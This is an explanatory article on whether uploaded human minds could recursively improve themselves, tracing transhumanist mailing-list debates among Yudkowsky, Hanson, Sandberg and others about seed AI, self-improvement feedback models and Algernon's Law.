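# Human self-modification and the emergence of recursively self-improving AI

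## The question and where it came from

Human self-modification means deliberately changing how one's own mind works. Coffee and meditation are mild forms of it. From the early 1990s, a small circle of programmers, economists and philosophers argued about a far more radical form, which would begin with copying a human brain into software. A person who existed as a program could in principle edit that program and run the edited version. If the edit made the person better at editing, the next edit could go further. Most of the circle were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The circle wanted to know whether this process could produce a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and whether it could do so before anyone built a superintelligent machine from scratch.

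The question took a concrete form in July 1999, when a participant on an internet mailing list who signed as den Otter proposed that serious transhumanists pool their resources, upload themselves at the same time and become superintelligent together, with security measures to stop anyone from going ahead in secret. Den Otter did not mind whether the group numbered 600 or 6,000. The proposal survives as quoted text in *Re: IA vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long rebuttal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a nineteen-year-old writer on AI.

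The scenario is useful even apart from the dispute. Several thousand people exist as software and can edit copies of themselves, but no superintelligence exists to help them. The question is whether a mind that keeps improving itself would emerge from this population and, if so, whether it would be one of these people or a separate program they wrote.

### What an upload is

An upload is a human mind running as software copied from a particular brain. Later writers often prefer the term "whole brain emulation", or "em" for short. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) describes three steps for making one. The first is to scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and feeding them into automated microscopes. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves.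 The third is to run the result on a powerful computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) wrote that it was far beyond the abilities of the time and might not be feasible even in theory.

"Emulation" has a technical meaning here. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe a system by a state x that changes under a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also the same, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A program that had learned to write letters in a dead person's style might pass as a simulation of their letter-writing. An upload would have working counterparts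 of the person's neurons, or of whatever smaller or larger units turn out to matter, so it would have parts that somebody could change.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the definition is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow and no copy will track its original for long. They suggest a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The upload then does something the original might equally well have done.

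Making an upload would take little knowledge of how thought works. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), comparing uploading to porting software to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, so long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. With a good enough model of each unit, its present state and its connections, the copy should act as the original did. Hanson therefore thought uploads might arrive before human-level AI, which he took to require writing the program from scratch. But an upload could be hard to improve, because both its makers and the upload itself might have no idea how most of it worked.

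An upload has an advantage over a brain because its entire state is data. A living brain stores memory and skill in the physical arrangement of its cells, and no one can read that arrangement out and write it into another skull. Hanson supposed that uploads would have wiring for reading and writing their state. An upload could then travel over a communication line or return from a backup after an accident. Somebody could also copy its state into a second machine while the first kept running, which would create two minds that began identical and diverged as their experiences differed. An operator could pause an upload by saving its state and not running it.

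Speed would depend on hardware. Hanson worked through a case with the molecular-scale computers that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory to run at human speed. By his figures, such a computer could run a mind at about 260 times that speed, so a year of experience would take about 34 hours. It would fit inside a body 7 millimetres tall and use roughly 16 watts. The hardware is imaginary and the brain requirement is a guess, so the estimate only illustrates the kind of difference the writers had in mind.

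The same property makes editing possible. In *>H: Upgrading*, part of a March 1999 exchange about what a newly uploaded person could do to their own mind, Yudkowsky (1999) mentioned in passing that he would make backups and operate on a duplicate, which no brain surgeon can do. The duplicate would also be a person, so a botched edit would still harm someone.

Not everyone in the debate accepted copying. Den Otter thought that a brain scan produces somebody else who merely resembles the original, and called the method "utterly useless from the individual's point of view". Yudkowsky answered, "So. No backups." This is a real difficulty, because a person who will enter software only by a route that avoids copying gives up the safest way to test a change before living with it. Bostrom notes that transhumanists have never agreed on whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person.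 For self-improvement, though, it is mostly enough that the upload acts and reasons as the original did.

### Seed AI and human enhancement

The rival route starts from a seed AI, a machine that is at first less able than a human but is built to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky (1999), who coined the term, explained it in a November message, *Re: AI*, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the overall architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to design new hardware by nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom. This process is called recursive self-improvement because each gain also raises the AI's ability to make the next one.

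A seed AI and an upload therefore begin with opposite handicaps. The seed AI would be "initially dumber than human" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *The Plan to Singularity*), but its programmers could write its code so that people could follow it. An upload would begin with the full abilities of an adult human, but its design would be a product of evolution that nobody had documented. Much of the later disagreement is about which handicap is worse.

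Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, an older program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and chip design. By 2002 he saw self-improvement as a fairly small part of the job. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI with benevolent goals. He did not explain how he reached these figures, but they suggest that he expected the main difficulty to be creating a general intelligence at all, which an upload would have from the start.

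Human enhancement means raising the intelligence of existing people, whether by drugs, genes, implants or uploading. The early texts call it "IA", for intelligence amplification, but they don't all use the term for the same thing. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used it for computer networks and for closer links between people and computers. His examples were mostly modest: chess teams of a human and a program, better software for meetings, a person with a doctorate at a good workstation. He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence (intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate interfaces, and biological improvement of the brain), and did not include uploading. Six years later, the mailing-list thread titled "IA vs. AI" was largely about uploading. So when a text of this period calls IA easier or safer than AI, it may be referring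 to a chess player with a laptop or to a mind that rewrites its own neurons, and evidence about one hardly applies to the other.

Self-modification ranges from adjusting a setting to replacing a part. "Redesign" is a useful word for the narrower case in which the change alters how a mind computes. An upload that runs faster or makes a hundred copies of itself has changed its circumstances a great deal, but it has not redesigned itself.

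### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The idea of self-improving machines is older than the mailing lists. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence its popular name, the Singularity, in the 1993 essay, which he first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge also asked whether people might reach that level of intelligence themselves, and the transhumanists took up this question.

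Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was a made-up opposite of entropy. The movement around it was optimistic and, at first, strongly libertarian. Hanson's essay on uploads appeared in the magazine. The institute's most important product was probably the Extropians email list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Bostrom, who knew the scene from the inside, writes that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", though he thinks the best threads on future technologies were well ahead of anything in print.

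Some of the discussion was organised. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and collected the 13 comments he received, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The commentators, Vinge and anyone else who wanted to join then debated on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Most of the material on self-modification is less organised and consists of quick replies to quick replies, in which people made up probabilities as they typed. The messages are good evidence of what their writers believed and which objections they had met, but much weaker evidence about uploads themselves.

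Yudkowsky wanted less talk and more planning. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported a complaint that members of the Extropians list spent too little time on what to do now, and in March 1999 he launched a separate list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which called for a nonprofit institute to build a seed AI. The moderated SL4 list, short for "Shock Level Four", opened on 6 February. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects.

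On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its stated purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute gave people who favoured building self-improving AI an organisation, while people who favoured enhancing humans had no equivalent. In an earlier *Re: IA vs. AI* message, Yudkowsky (1999) quotes one of the latter complaining during the 1999 thread of feeling alienated from the whole movement over the issue. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, and he later said the same of everything he had written up to 2002, so he may no longer hold his arguments from these years, even if they are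 still sound.

The same few people keep coming up. Yudkowsky argued for building AI first, while den Otter argued for uploading first. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) went as far as saying that a rational person would sacrifice almost anything to delay the Singularity until able to take part in it. Billy Brown, another Extropians regular, doubted that one uploaded human working alone would get very far before many others had uploaded too. As quoted in a later message, *Re: IA vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), More rejected den Otter's premise that a superintelligence would want total control, and held that even extremely powerful beings would gain from cooperation and exchange. Hanson was interested in what copying would do to wages, population and values.

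Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, tried on SL4 to sort self-modification into levels by how deep in the brain the changes went. Szegedy (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, doubted that anyone could make the levels mathematically precise. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden during the 1990s, later wrote the most detailed technical study of uploading with Nick Bostrom. Some of these people still debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute.

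### Three questions in one argument

The posters tended to argue about several things at once. In a message of July 1999, Yudkowsky argued that human minds do not tolerate changes to their architecture, that a large group could never upgrade at the same pace, and that transhumanists should therefore put their effort into AI. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Could an upload, without help from a superintelligence, change itself in a way that makes it better at making the next change? That depends on how much of a brain anyone can understand, how well a mind survives alteration, and whether the gains continue. The question is complicated by the possibility of copying uploads and running them faster. A thousand fast copies of a good neuroscientist would be no cleverer than the original, but they would do far more research, and they might use it to redesign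 themselves or to write a seed AI. If they wrote a seed AI, uploads would have led to a self-improving mind without any of them becoming one.

How fast self-modification would spread depends on social factors such as cost, law, trust and fear of falling behind. One person's successful edit might stay secret, become a product, or pass to every upload within a day. Den Otter's plan needs a group that can stay united while its members change. Yudkowsky thought there was zero chance of doing that with millions of people.

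The answers affect which of the arguments hold up. Around 2000, these writers gave practical advice about which technology to fund, which to slow down, and whether to trust an uploaded human with great power more readily than a machine. Only some of that advice depends on uploads being able to improve themselves. Den Otter's case for holding AI back, for example, loses most of its appeal if the first people to upload cannot get any smarter.

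## What makes self-improvement recursive

An upload might find one edit that made it cleverer and then find no more. In February 2002, members of the SL4 mailing list tried to define what separates a one-off gain like this from recursive self-improvement.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Goertzel proposed three levels of self-modification, which survive as quotations in Yudkowsky's reply of 27 February. A mind on the first level, like the present human brain, has fixed basic learning machinery but can change the methods it builds on top. For example, a student who learns to check a proof has a new way of learning, while their neurons strengthen and weaken connections as before. On the second level, a mind changes the properties of its parts, for example by adding new neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons) or altering how well its neurons conduct. On the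 third, it replaces neurons, synapses and supporting cells with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky answered with his own distinction, between weak and strong self-improvement. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly as intelligent as it was. Evolution improved the genes of early humans this way, and human brains have improved culture this way. Each gain made further gains easier without making evolution or the brain a smarter improver. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky classed Goertzel's first level as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong.

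He concluded from this that a strongly self-improving mind need not follow the roughly exponential growth of human culture. It might grow more slowly at first, because its ability to improve itself starts out weak, and faster later on.

On the same day, Szegedy objected that Goertzel had confused what a mind is made of with how it is organised. Almost any reasonably complex system can in principle run any program that another can, so the levels can differ only in efficiency. Proving even that difference would require choosing a task and a measure of efficiency and then showing a gap, which is extremely hard. Szegedy was right that the levels do not differ in what is possible, but an upload would mostly want efficiency. If a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, as Hanson guessed, a person doing one instruction per second by hand would take about 30 million years to simulate a second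 of thought.

Goertzel himself soon softened the distinction. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) considered a brain chip for fast arithmetic, and the difference between adding one and learning a new skill seemed to him "mainly one of extent". He still thought that a finite system with fixed basic components must have a ceiling on its intelligence, so a mind will eventually have to change those components to keep improving.

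Four years later Eric Baum, author of *What is Thought?*, told SL4 that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He argued that discoveries such as the axiomatic method, which people pass on through language, improve thought itself. Yudkowsky replied that Baum should try thinking his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, which he called a cheap shot but a valid one. In his view, culture teaches people to make better use of brains they did not design and cannot redesign, and the same lessons do very little for a chimpanzee. Baum's examples show that weak self-improvement includes some feedback to the improver. Yudkowsky's answer is that this feedback stops at a certain depth, whereas an upload could go deeper because its neurons would be data it could edit.

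### Six changes to a mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, gave a practical test for this kind of feedback, which is to give a system more of whatever it accumulates and see whether it then accumulates faster. Someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500 raises their income only once. Someone else invests half of any money they receive. If this person unexpectedly receives $10,000, their income rises, and the extra income raises it further. Yudkowsky guessed that chip engineers with computers from ten years in the future would double the power of chips every 17 months instead of every 18, which is very weak feedback. A commenter disagreed, arguing that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers.

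Most education is not recursive self-improvement. A physics course adds knowledge but doesn't change the mechanisms the student learns with, so it doesn't improve the improver in Yudkowsky's sense. A neuroscience course for an uploaded mind that can edit itself is harder to classify, because the mind would use the knowledge to choose its next edit. The course is still weak self-improvement, but it might make strong self-improvement possible.

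A stimulant does change the machinery of thought, since it alters how neurons signal to each other, and it improves the improver for a few hours. But a chemist who takes the drug is not much more likely to invent a far better one, and a second dose adds little to the first. Goertzel's second level therefore includes changes that improve the improver once without leading to further improvements.

A brain implant makes a patient's self-improvement directly recursive only if it helps them design the next implant. Goertzel's chip could multiply two huge numbers in a tenth of a second, which would help the designer only if slow arithmetic was holding them back. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls improvement "indirect" when unenhanced scientists produce each new version of a system. A patient who returns to the clinic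 every few years for a better chip fits that description.

An upload running ten times faster would do ten years of research in one calendar year, but each year it experienced would be no more productive than before. Yampolskiy excludes this sort of gain. In his view, a system becomes better at improving itself if it engineers a better type of memory, but not if it just buys more memory. That seems right for a single hardware purchase, but it is less clear when the uploads design the chips they run on, because each gain in speed then brings the next one sooner.

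The writers disagreed most directly about enlarging a brain region. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, thought that extra neurons would make a mental faculty faster, less tiring to use, and finer-grained. He illustrated this by saying that knowing a trillion words is no substitute for having the concept of a letter. He admitted that his evidence was personal observation and hard to prove. When he repeated the claim on the Extropians list in January 1999, Sandberg replied as a neuroscientist that "it is the connection structure that makes us smart". Sandberg argued that extra neurons help only if they are connected in the right way, and noted that a known mouse gene already caused enormous brain growth. If Yudkowsky was right, enlarging a region would make an upload better at improving itself, at least where that region contributes to reasoning or design, but if Sandberg was right,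 the upload would still have to find a way to become smarter.

An upload that rewrites its learning rule is the clearest example of strong self-improvement, because the rule governs how the upload acquires every later skill, including skill at rewriting learning rules. But the edit might help it learn languages and not neuroscience, in which case the upload would be no better at improving itself.

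Later writers disagree on how much of this the word "recursive" should cover. Yampolskiy requires a system to get better at improving itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore be true in Forethought's sense but false in Yampolskiy's.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

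An improver may get better without improving enough to keep going. Yudkowsky had tried to address this problem in *Singularity Analysis* using three quantities. Power is raw computing capacity, and efficiency is how much intelligence a system gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence includes the ability to rewrite one's own code, so a more intelligent system can make itself more efficient, which in turn makes it more intelligent.

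An upload can also illustrate the loop that Yudkowsky described for seed AI. Suppose the upload finds a way to simulate its own neurons with half the computation. On the same hardware, it can then use the other half for a larger working memory, which may help it find another saving.

A system reaches a bottleneck when more intelligence yields almost no further efficiency. At what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. At the later "Singularity Point", the system is intelligent enough to design better hardware, which increases its power as well.

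He guessed that an AI would get stuck before it understood its own architecture, because until then it could only tune its existing parts. Once it understood how they fitted together, it could write new abilities for itself. As a precedent he cited Eurisko, which had stalled because it could not program new domains. He therefore expected a bottleneck, then a "sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and quickly pass it. He attached "no great force" to the claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck.

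Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to state the argument more exactly. In their exchange of 1 October 1998, which Yudkowsky forwarded to the list in *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Hanson rewrote the model as equations. With P for power, O for optimisation (the new name for efficiency) and I for intelligence, an AI that worked only on its intelligence would improve it at a rate C(P, O, I), and similar functions A and B would govern the other two. Yudkowsky accepted this and considered the case where power and optimisation stay fixed. The first gain in intelligence is C(P, O, I). Adding this to I and applying C again gives the second gain, and so on. The AI has hit a bottleneck if the sum of all the gains is small, and has made a breakthrough if it is large.

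Hanson then pointed out that this lists two possibilities without showing that a breakthrough is plausible. Yudkowsky replied that whenever a quantity's growth rate depends on its own size, the curve is "either flat or sharp" for any reasonable function. That is false, because a quantity whose growth rate is the square root of its size grows with the square of time, which is neither flat nor explosive. By 2008 he was saying that a process whose output feeds back into it can "bottleneck for a billion years" if that output is flat or bounded. The model describes the possibilities well but gives no evidence about which of them is real.

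### How much each gain yields

A cruder calculation, which is not taken from Yudkowsky or Hanson, makes the possibilities easier to see. Suppose that an upload makes a first gain of g points, on whatever scale measures its ability to improve minds. Suppose also that each gain enables a further gain k times as large. In the terms of the 1998 model, k is the efficiency gained per unit of intelligence multiplied by the intelligence gained per unit of efficiency. The total is

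g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

When k is below 1, this sum approaches g/(1 − k). When k is 1 or more, it grows without limit. For a first gain of 10 points:

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | no limit |

The result is very sensitive to k when k is near 1. Nobody has measured k for an upload, and an error of a tenth in estimating it could make the difference between predicting a modest improvement and an unlimited one. Even with k below 1, the total could be large if the first gain is large. Turchin (2018) similarly argues in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that many small, non-recursive improvements to hardware, learning and code could add up to a mild superintelligence.

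In practice, k probably changes as self-improvement proceeds. Yampolskiy gives the example of running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. It might speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time, by 3 per cent the second (0.15 times the first gain), and not at all after a few more rounds.

Suppose instead that k starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.01 for every point gained. After the first gain of 10 points, k is 1.4, so the next gain is 14. The following gains are 17.6, 19.1, 17.1, 12.3 and 7.4, and the total levels off at about 105. The gains grow through the first four rounds, so an observer might reasonably expect them to keep growing. If k falls only a tenth as fast, the total levels off at about 940. A falling k therefore stops the process, but perhaps not until the upload is far beyond human level.

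The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is largely about whether k falls or rises. Hanson, as quoted in Yudkowsky's message of 8 September 1998, argued that people try the easy, big improvements first, so although smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, the remaining ones are harder. Yudkowsky thought that k could jump once a mind understood its own architecture, because new classes of improvement would become possible. He also denied that history was much of a guide, writing that evolution improving humans is "A" being optimised by "B", while a seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C".

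Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that cultures already change themselves by choosing what to teach the young, and are as "self-enhancing" as anyone could like. Their growth has sometimes sped up suddenly, but the level they reached has never jumped. He also cited Eurisko as evidence against Yudkowsky, because Lenat himself had concluded from it that further progress would depend on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson's evidence is better than Yudkowsky's, which was mostly an impression of how AI research had gone. But Hanson's cases all involve brains whose workings stayed the same, so they don't settle what would happen if those workings changed.

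Both positions fit into a scheme that Yudkowsky (2013) later set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces, and compared three cases. If k is below 1, returns dwindle and growth ends in a "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that a mind can design. In the crude calculation, this means that k stays at 1.

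Self-improvement could stall if each round adds much less than the last. For example, a thousand units of mental work might bring an improvement of only log(1,000), or about 6.908. Reinvesting that improvement gives log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, so the second round adds less than a hundredth of a unit.

### Human level as a bottleneck

Max More raised a different objection in his comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he did not see why it should quickly lead to anything much smarter. He argued that speeding up a mind does not make it smarter, since a very fast-thinking dog still cannot play chess. Many human-level minds already exist, some of them working on cognitive science, and they have not raised themselves to a higher level of intelligence. He thought that great improvements in intelligence might take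 years, decades or even centuries.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this "the best objection raised" and restated it more sharply. All humans are about equally intelligent compared with other animals or possible machines. That might be a coincidence, or it might reflect a universal bottleneck, in which case an AI could well stop at the same level.

He replied that human intelligence has never been put to this test. "We don't wire our own brains," he wrote in *Singularity Analysis*. Genes specify a process that wires the brain during development, and it works nothing like a human engineer. Any bottleneck would be in that process. He separately argued that brains stopped growing because extra neurons need energy, and the brain already uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply.

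This answers the stronger version of the objection. The narrow range of human ability is evidence about evolution and development, and only weak evidence about what a human-level engineer could do with full access to a brain. Cognitive scientists have not made themselves smarter partly because they have had no means of editing their own neurons. But More's main point stands, because Yudkowsky removed a reason for believing in a barrier at human level without showing that there is none. He allowed that an AI with just the wrong mix of hardware and efficiency might be stuck at human level for up to ten years, a figure he did not derive.

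Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an AI to break through are also weaker for uploads. He thought that a human-equivalent AI would have a built-in sense for code, much as people have a visual cortex for shapes, and would therefore program far better than its makers. An upload would start without that sense, and its brain would be undocumented. He briefly considered what would happen if he could reprogram his own neurons using only his brain's resources. He did not know whether he could reach the Transcend Point or even optimise anything, and he suspected that he would "accidentally cripple [himself] before reaching takeoff".

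### Sandberg's objections

In January 1999 Billy Brown described a scenario on the Extropians list in which a self-enhancing AI goes from slightly superhuman to superintelligent within days. Sandberg replied that the scenario rested on "a lot of unsaid assumptions", including the time scale, and asked why the process should take days rather than milliseconds or centuries.

Yudkowsky answered that he expected milliseconds, and had said "hours or days" only so that people would not dismiss the claim as hyperbole. He added that centuries were equally plausible if there was a bottleneck. Brown calculated that an AI with hardware 100 times faster than a brain and programming another 100 times more efficient would still need almost an hour for a job that takes a person a year. He expected major changes to its architecture to take several person-years of work, so people could watch the first few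 rounds of self-improvement. His range for the actual speed was from a thousandth of human speed to a billion times faster, which means a year's programming could take anywhere from a thousand years to about three hundredths of a second.

Sandberg's question therefore went unanswered, and no value of k could have answered it, because k measures the size of the next gain, not how long it takes to arrive. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942 with a k of 1.0006. Its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Uploads would also face delays, such as waiting for experimental results.

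Sandberg also doubted that a clever mind could invent whatever it needed. Yudkowsky had asked how long a modern person, sent back a hundred thousand years, would take to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. Sandberg replied that this would depend on what the traveller already knew about waterwheels and smelting metal, and that "smartness is a poor substitute for skill". Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could look things up on the internet. That works for knowledge somebody has already written down, but an upload could not look up what would happen if it changed a particular circuit in its own brain, because nobody has tried.

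The last of these doubts concerned combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every added choice. If a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices and the designer can judge only complete designs, there are 2^100 to consider, and doubling the computing power allows for just one more choice. Then k would be tiny. Yudkowsky expected the AI's searches to be guided well enough to avoid this, but he gave no argument. Brown explicitly assumed that higher intelligence "does not require some extraordinary explosion in computer power", and conceded that the scenario fails without this assumption.

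In 2006, Yudkowsky replied to Baum's claim that finding the software for intelligence is NP-hard, which means roughly that the search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every improvement were that hard to find, Yudkowsky argued, evolution would have needed exponentially more generations for each equal step in intelligence, and the record of human ancestry shows no such pattern. He accepted a qualification from another list member, Justin Corwin, that evolution may have been working at the bottom of the range of possible designs, where big improvements are still easy to find. An upload would start from the design evolution had reached, so its room to improve would depend on how many easy improvements evolution had missed.

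## Whether an upload could redesign its own mind

Even if evolution did miss some easy improvements, an upload could exploit them only if four things were true:

1. It has access to the data and rules that make up its mind, and can change them.
2. It understands enough of them to predict what a change will do.
3. Some of the changes within its reach would make it more capable.
4. It can try a change without ruining itself.

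Access to its own mind is the easiest requirement for an upload to meet, because the upload is data, although whoever owns the computer could refuse permission. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online analysis from 2026, counts 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses in a human brain, and allows about 100 bits to describe each synapse, or roughly two petabytes in total. An upload would need more than five million years to inspect every synapse at one per second. It would have to rely on software to summarise the data, and somebody would have to know what was worth summarising.

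### A mind without readable source code

Hanson's comparison with porting software implies that people could copy a brain without understanding it. In their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished detailed knowledge of a brain from functional understanding. Detailed knowledge covers how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals, while functional understanding covers why it is wired that way. For example, rhythmic firing across the brain might bind separate features into one concept. A correct model of the neurons would produce this rhythm even if nobody had noticed it or knew what it was for. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might learn every part and interaction in the brain and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

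This helps anyone who wants to make an upload but hinders an upload that wants to redesign itself. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to tangled, decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the machine instructions left after a compiler has stripped out most of what made a program readable to people. He thought that even with dozens of such programs to compare, it would be very hard to work out a general design for a financial system.

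Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, objected that uploads would not be much like today's software. An upload would be harder to redesign in one respect, because no readable version of the brain's code ever existed. But it might survive fairly rough edits. A random change to a program often crashes it, while people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can sometimes still think and speak. Improving the upload would still be much harder than making changes it could survive.

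Billy Brown had already raised the obscurity argument in March 1999, when he described the brain as a huge mass of connected neural networks and doubted that a lone upload could improve it much. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Upgrading*, thought the situation was "even worse than that". He expected it to be impossible to "chunk" the brain's low-level algorithms, that is, to group them into units large enough to think with. He compared the task to finding the spirit of a work of art by examining it pixel by pixel. People can make sense of what they see because their visual cortex groups it for them, but nobody has a comparable faculty for neurons. Yudkowsky called such a faculty a "domdule", and he thought that neural code would stay opaque to any mind without the right one.

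The argument is persuasive about the limits an upload would start with, but less persuasive that those limits would be permanent. An upload would be far easier to study than any living brain, because a researcher could record every neuron at once, change a single synapse and rerun the same second of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom expected even a static list of a brain's parts to help research, as genomics had helped cell biology. Yudkowsky also wrote that "we would get there eventually".

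Nobody knows how long it would take before uploads could redesign their own minds. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that people might one day learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, but only at the end of the era of uploads, which could last a very long time for uploads running at high speed. If he was right, the first uploads would be ordinary people in strange circumstances, and redesign would come much later.

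### The edits Yudkowsky would have tried first

Yudkowsky planned to work around the obscurity by starting with the interfaces between brain modules rather than the modules themselves, because the signals between two regions presumably have a simpler format than the processing inside either. Someone who could read those signals could process them further, connect a new module alongside the old ones, or replace an old module entirely. Programmers can similarly replace old software that nobody understands any more if they have documentation of its inputs and outputs.

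He would also try to reprogram the visual cortex to model neurons instead of light, choosing it because scientists understand it relatively well. If this worked, an upload might take in a pattern of neural activity as easily as a sighted person takes in a face. With that ability, he would look for modules that search a tree of possibilities and give them more computing power to raise general intelligence.

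The visual-cortex edit is the recursive one, because it would make the upload better at choosing later edits, though not cleverer in general. But to make this edit, somebody would already have to know how to present neurons to the visual cortex and how to pass the results on to the rest of the mind. An upload could get part of the benefit without any edit by looking at good diagrams and animations of its own brain.

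The search edit depends on human reasoning containing modules of that kind, which Yudkowsky assumed but did not show. Extra power may also help little, because if each step in a search offers ten options, a module with ten times the power can search only one step further ahead.

Interfaces are the most promising item on the list, but Yudkowsky (1996) had earlier observed in *Algernon's Law* that modules for evolutionarily recent abilities, including most rational thought, tend not to have clear locations in the brain. If reasoning is spread across many regions, there may be no narrow channel where an upload could tap it or plug in a replacement. The emotions often do have identifiable locations, but a new module there would be less useful to an upload trying to become a better scientist.

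Brown thought that an AI modelled closely on the brain would face the same problems, and would improve much more slowly than one whose design people could follow. Yudkowsky agreed, adding only that good documentation of the interfaces would help in either case. They disagreed about how much a single upload could do, but both regarded the brain's undocumented design as a serious handicap.

### Algernon's Law

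Obscurity would matter less if large improvements were simple, such as a little more of one chemical. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky argued that simple improvements have drawbacks. His law states, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant.

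He reasoned that the human brain grew enormously in recent evolution, and that all the major natural mutations seem to have occurred already. If one of them had given a large boost without drawbacks, it would have spread through the species. Since people lack this boost, any simple change that would produce it probably has side effects that outweighed the benefit.

Algernon's Law covers only simple changes. As Clark (1996) objected in *Algernon's Law*, nature has not found every good idea, including the wheel, but no single mutation turns a leg into a wheel. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, quoted a more useful point from Michael Bowling, that the law concerns the survival of a person's genes and does not limit how much cleverer that person can become. An upload would not pass on genes in the usual way, so a change that natural selection rejected might suit it well.

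The meaning of "simple" also changes for an upload. In Yudkowsky's argument, a change is simple if a mutation could produce it. With one command, programmers could make some changes to an upload that no mutation could produce, such as duplicating every neuron in one region. The law provides no evidence about whether those changes would help.

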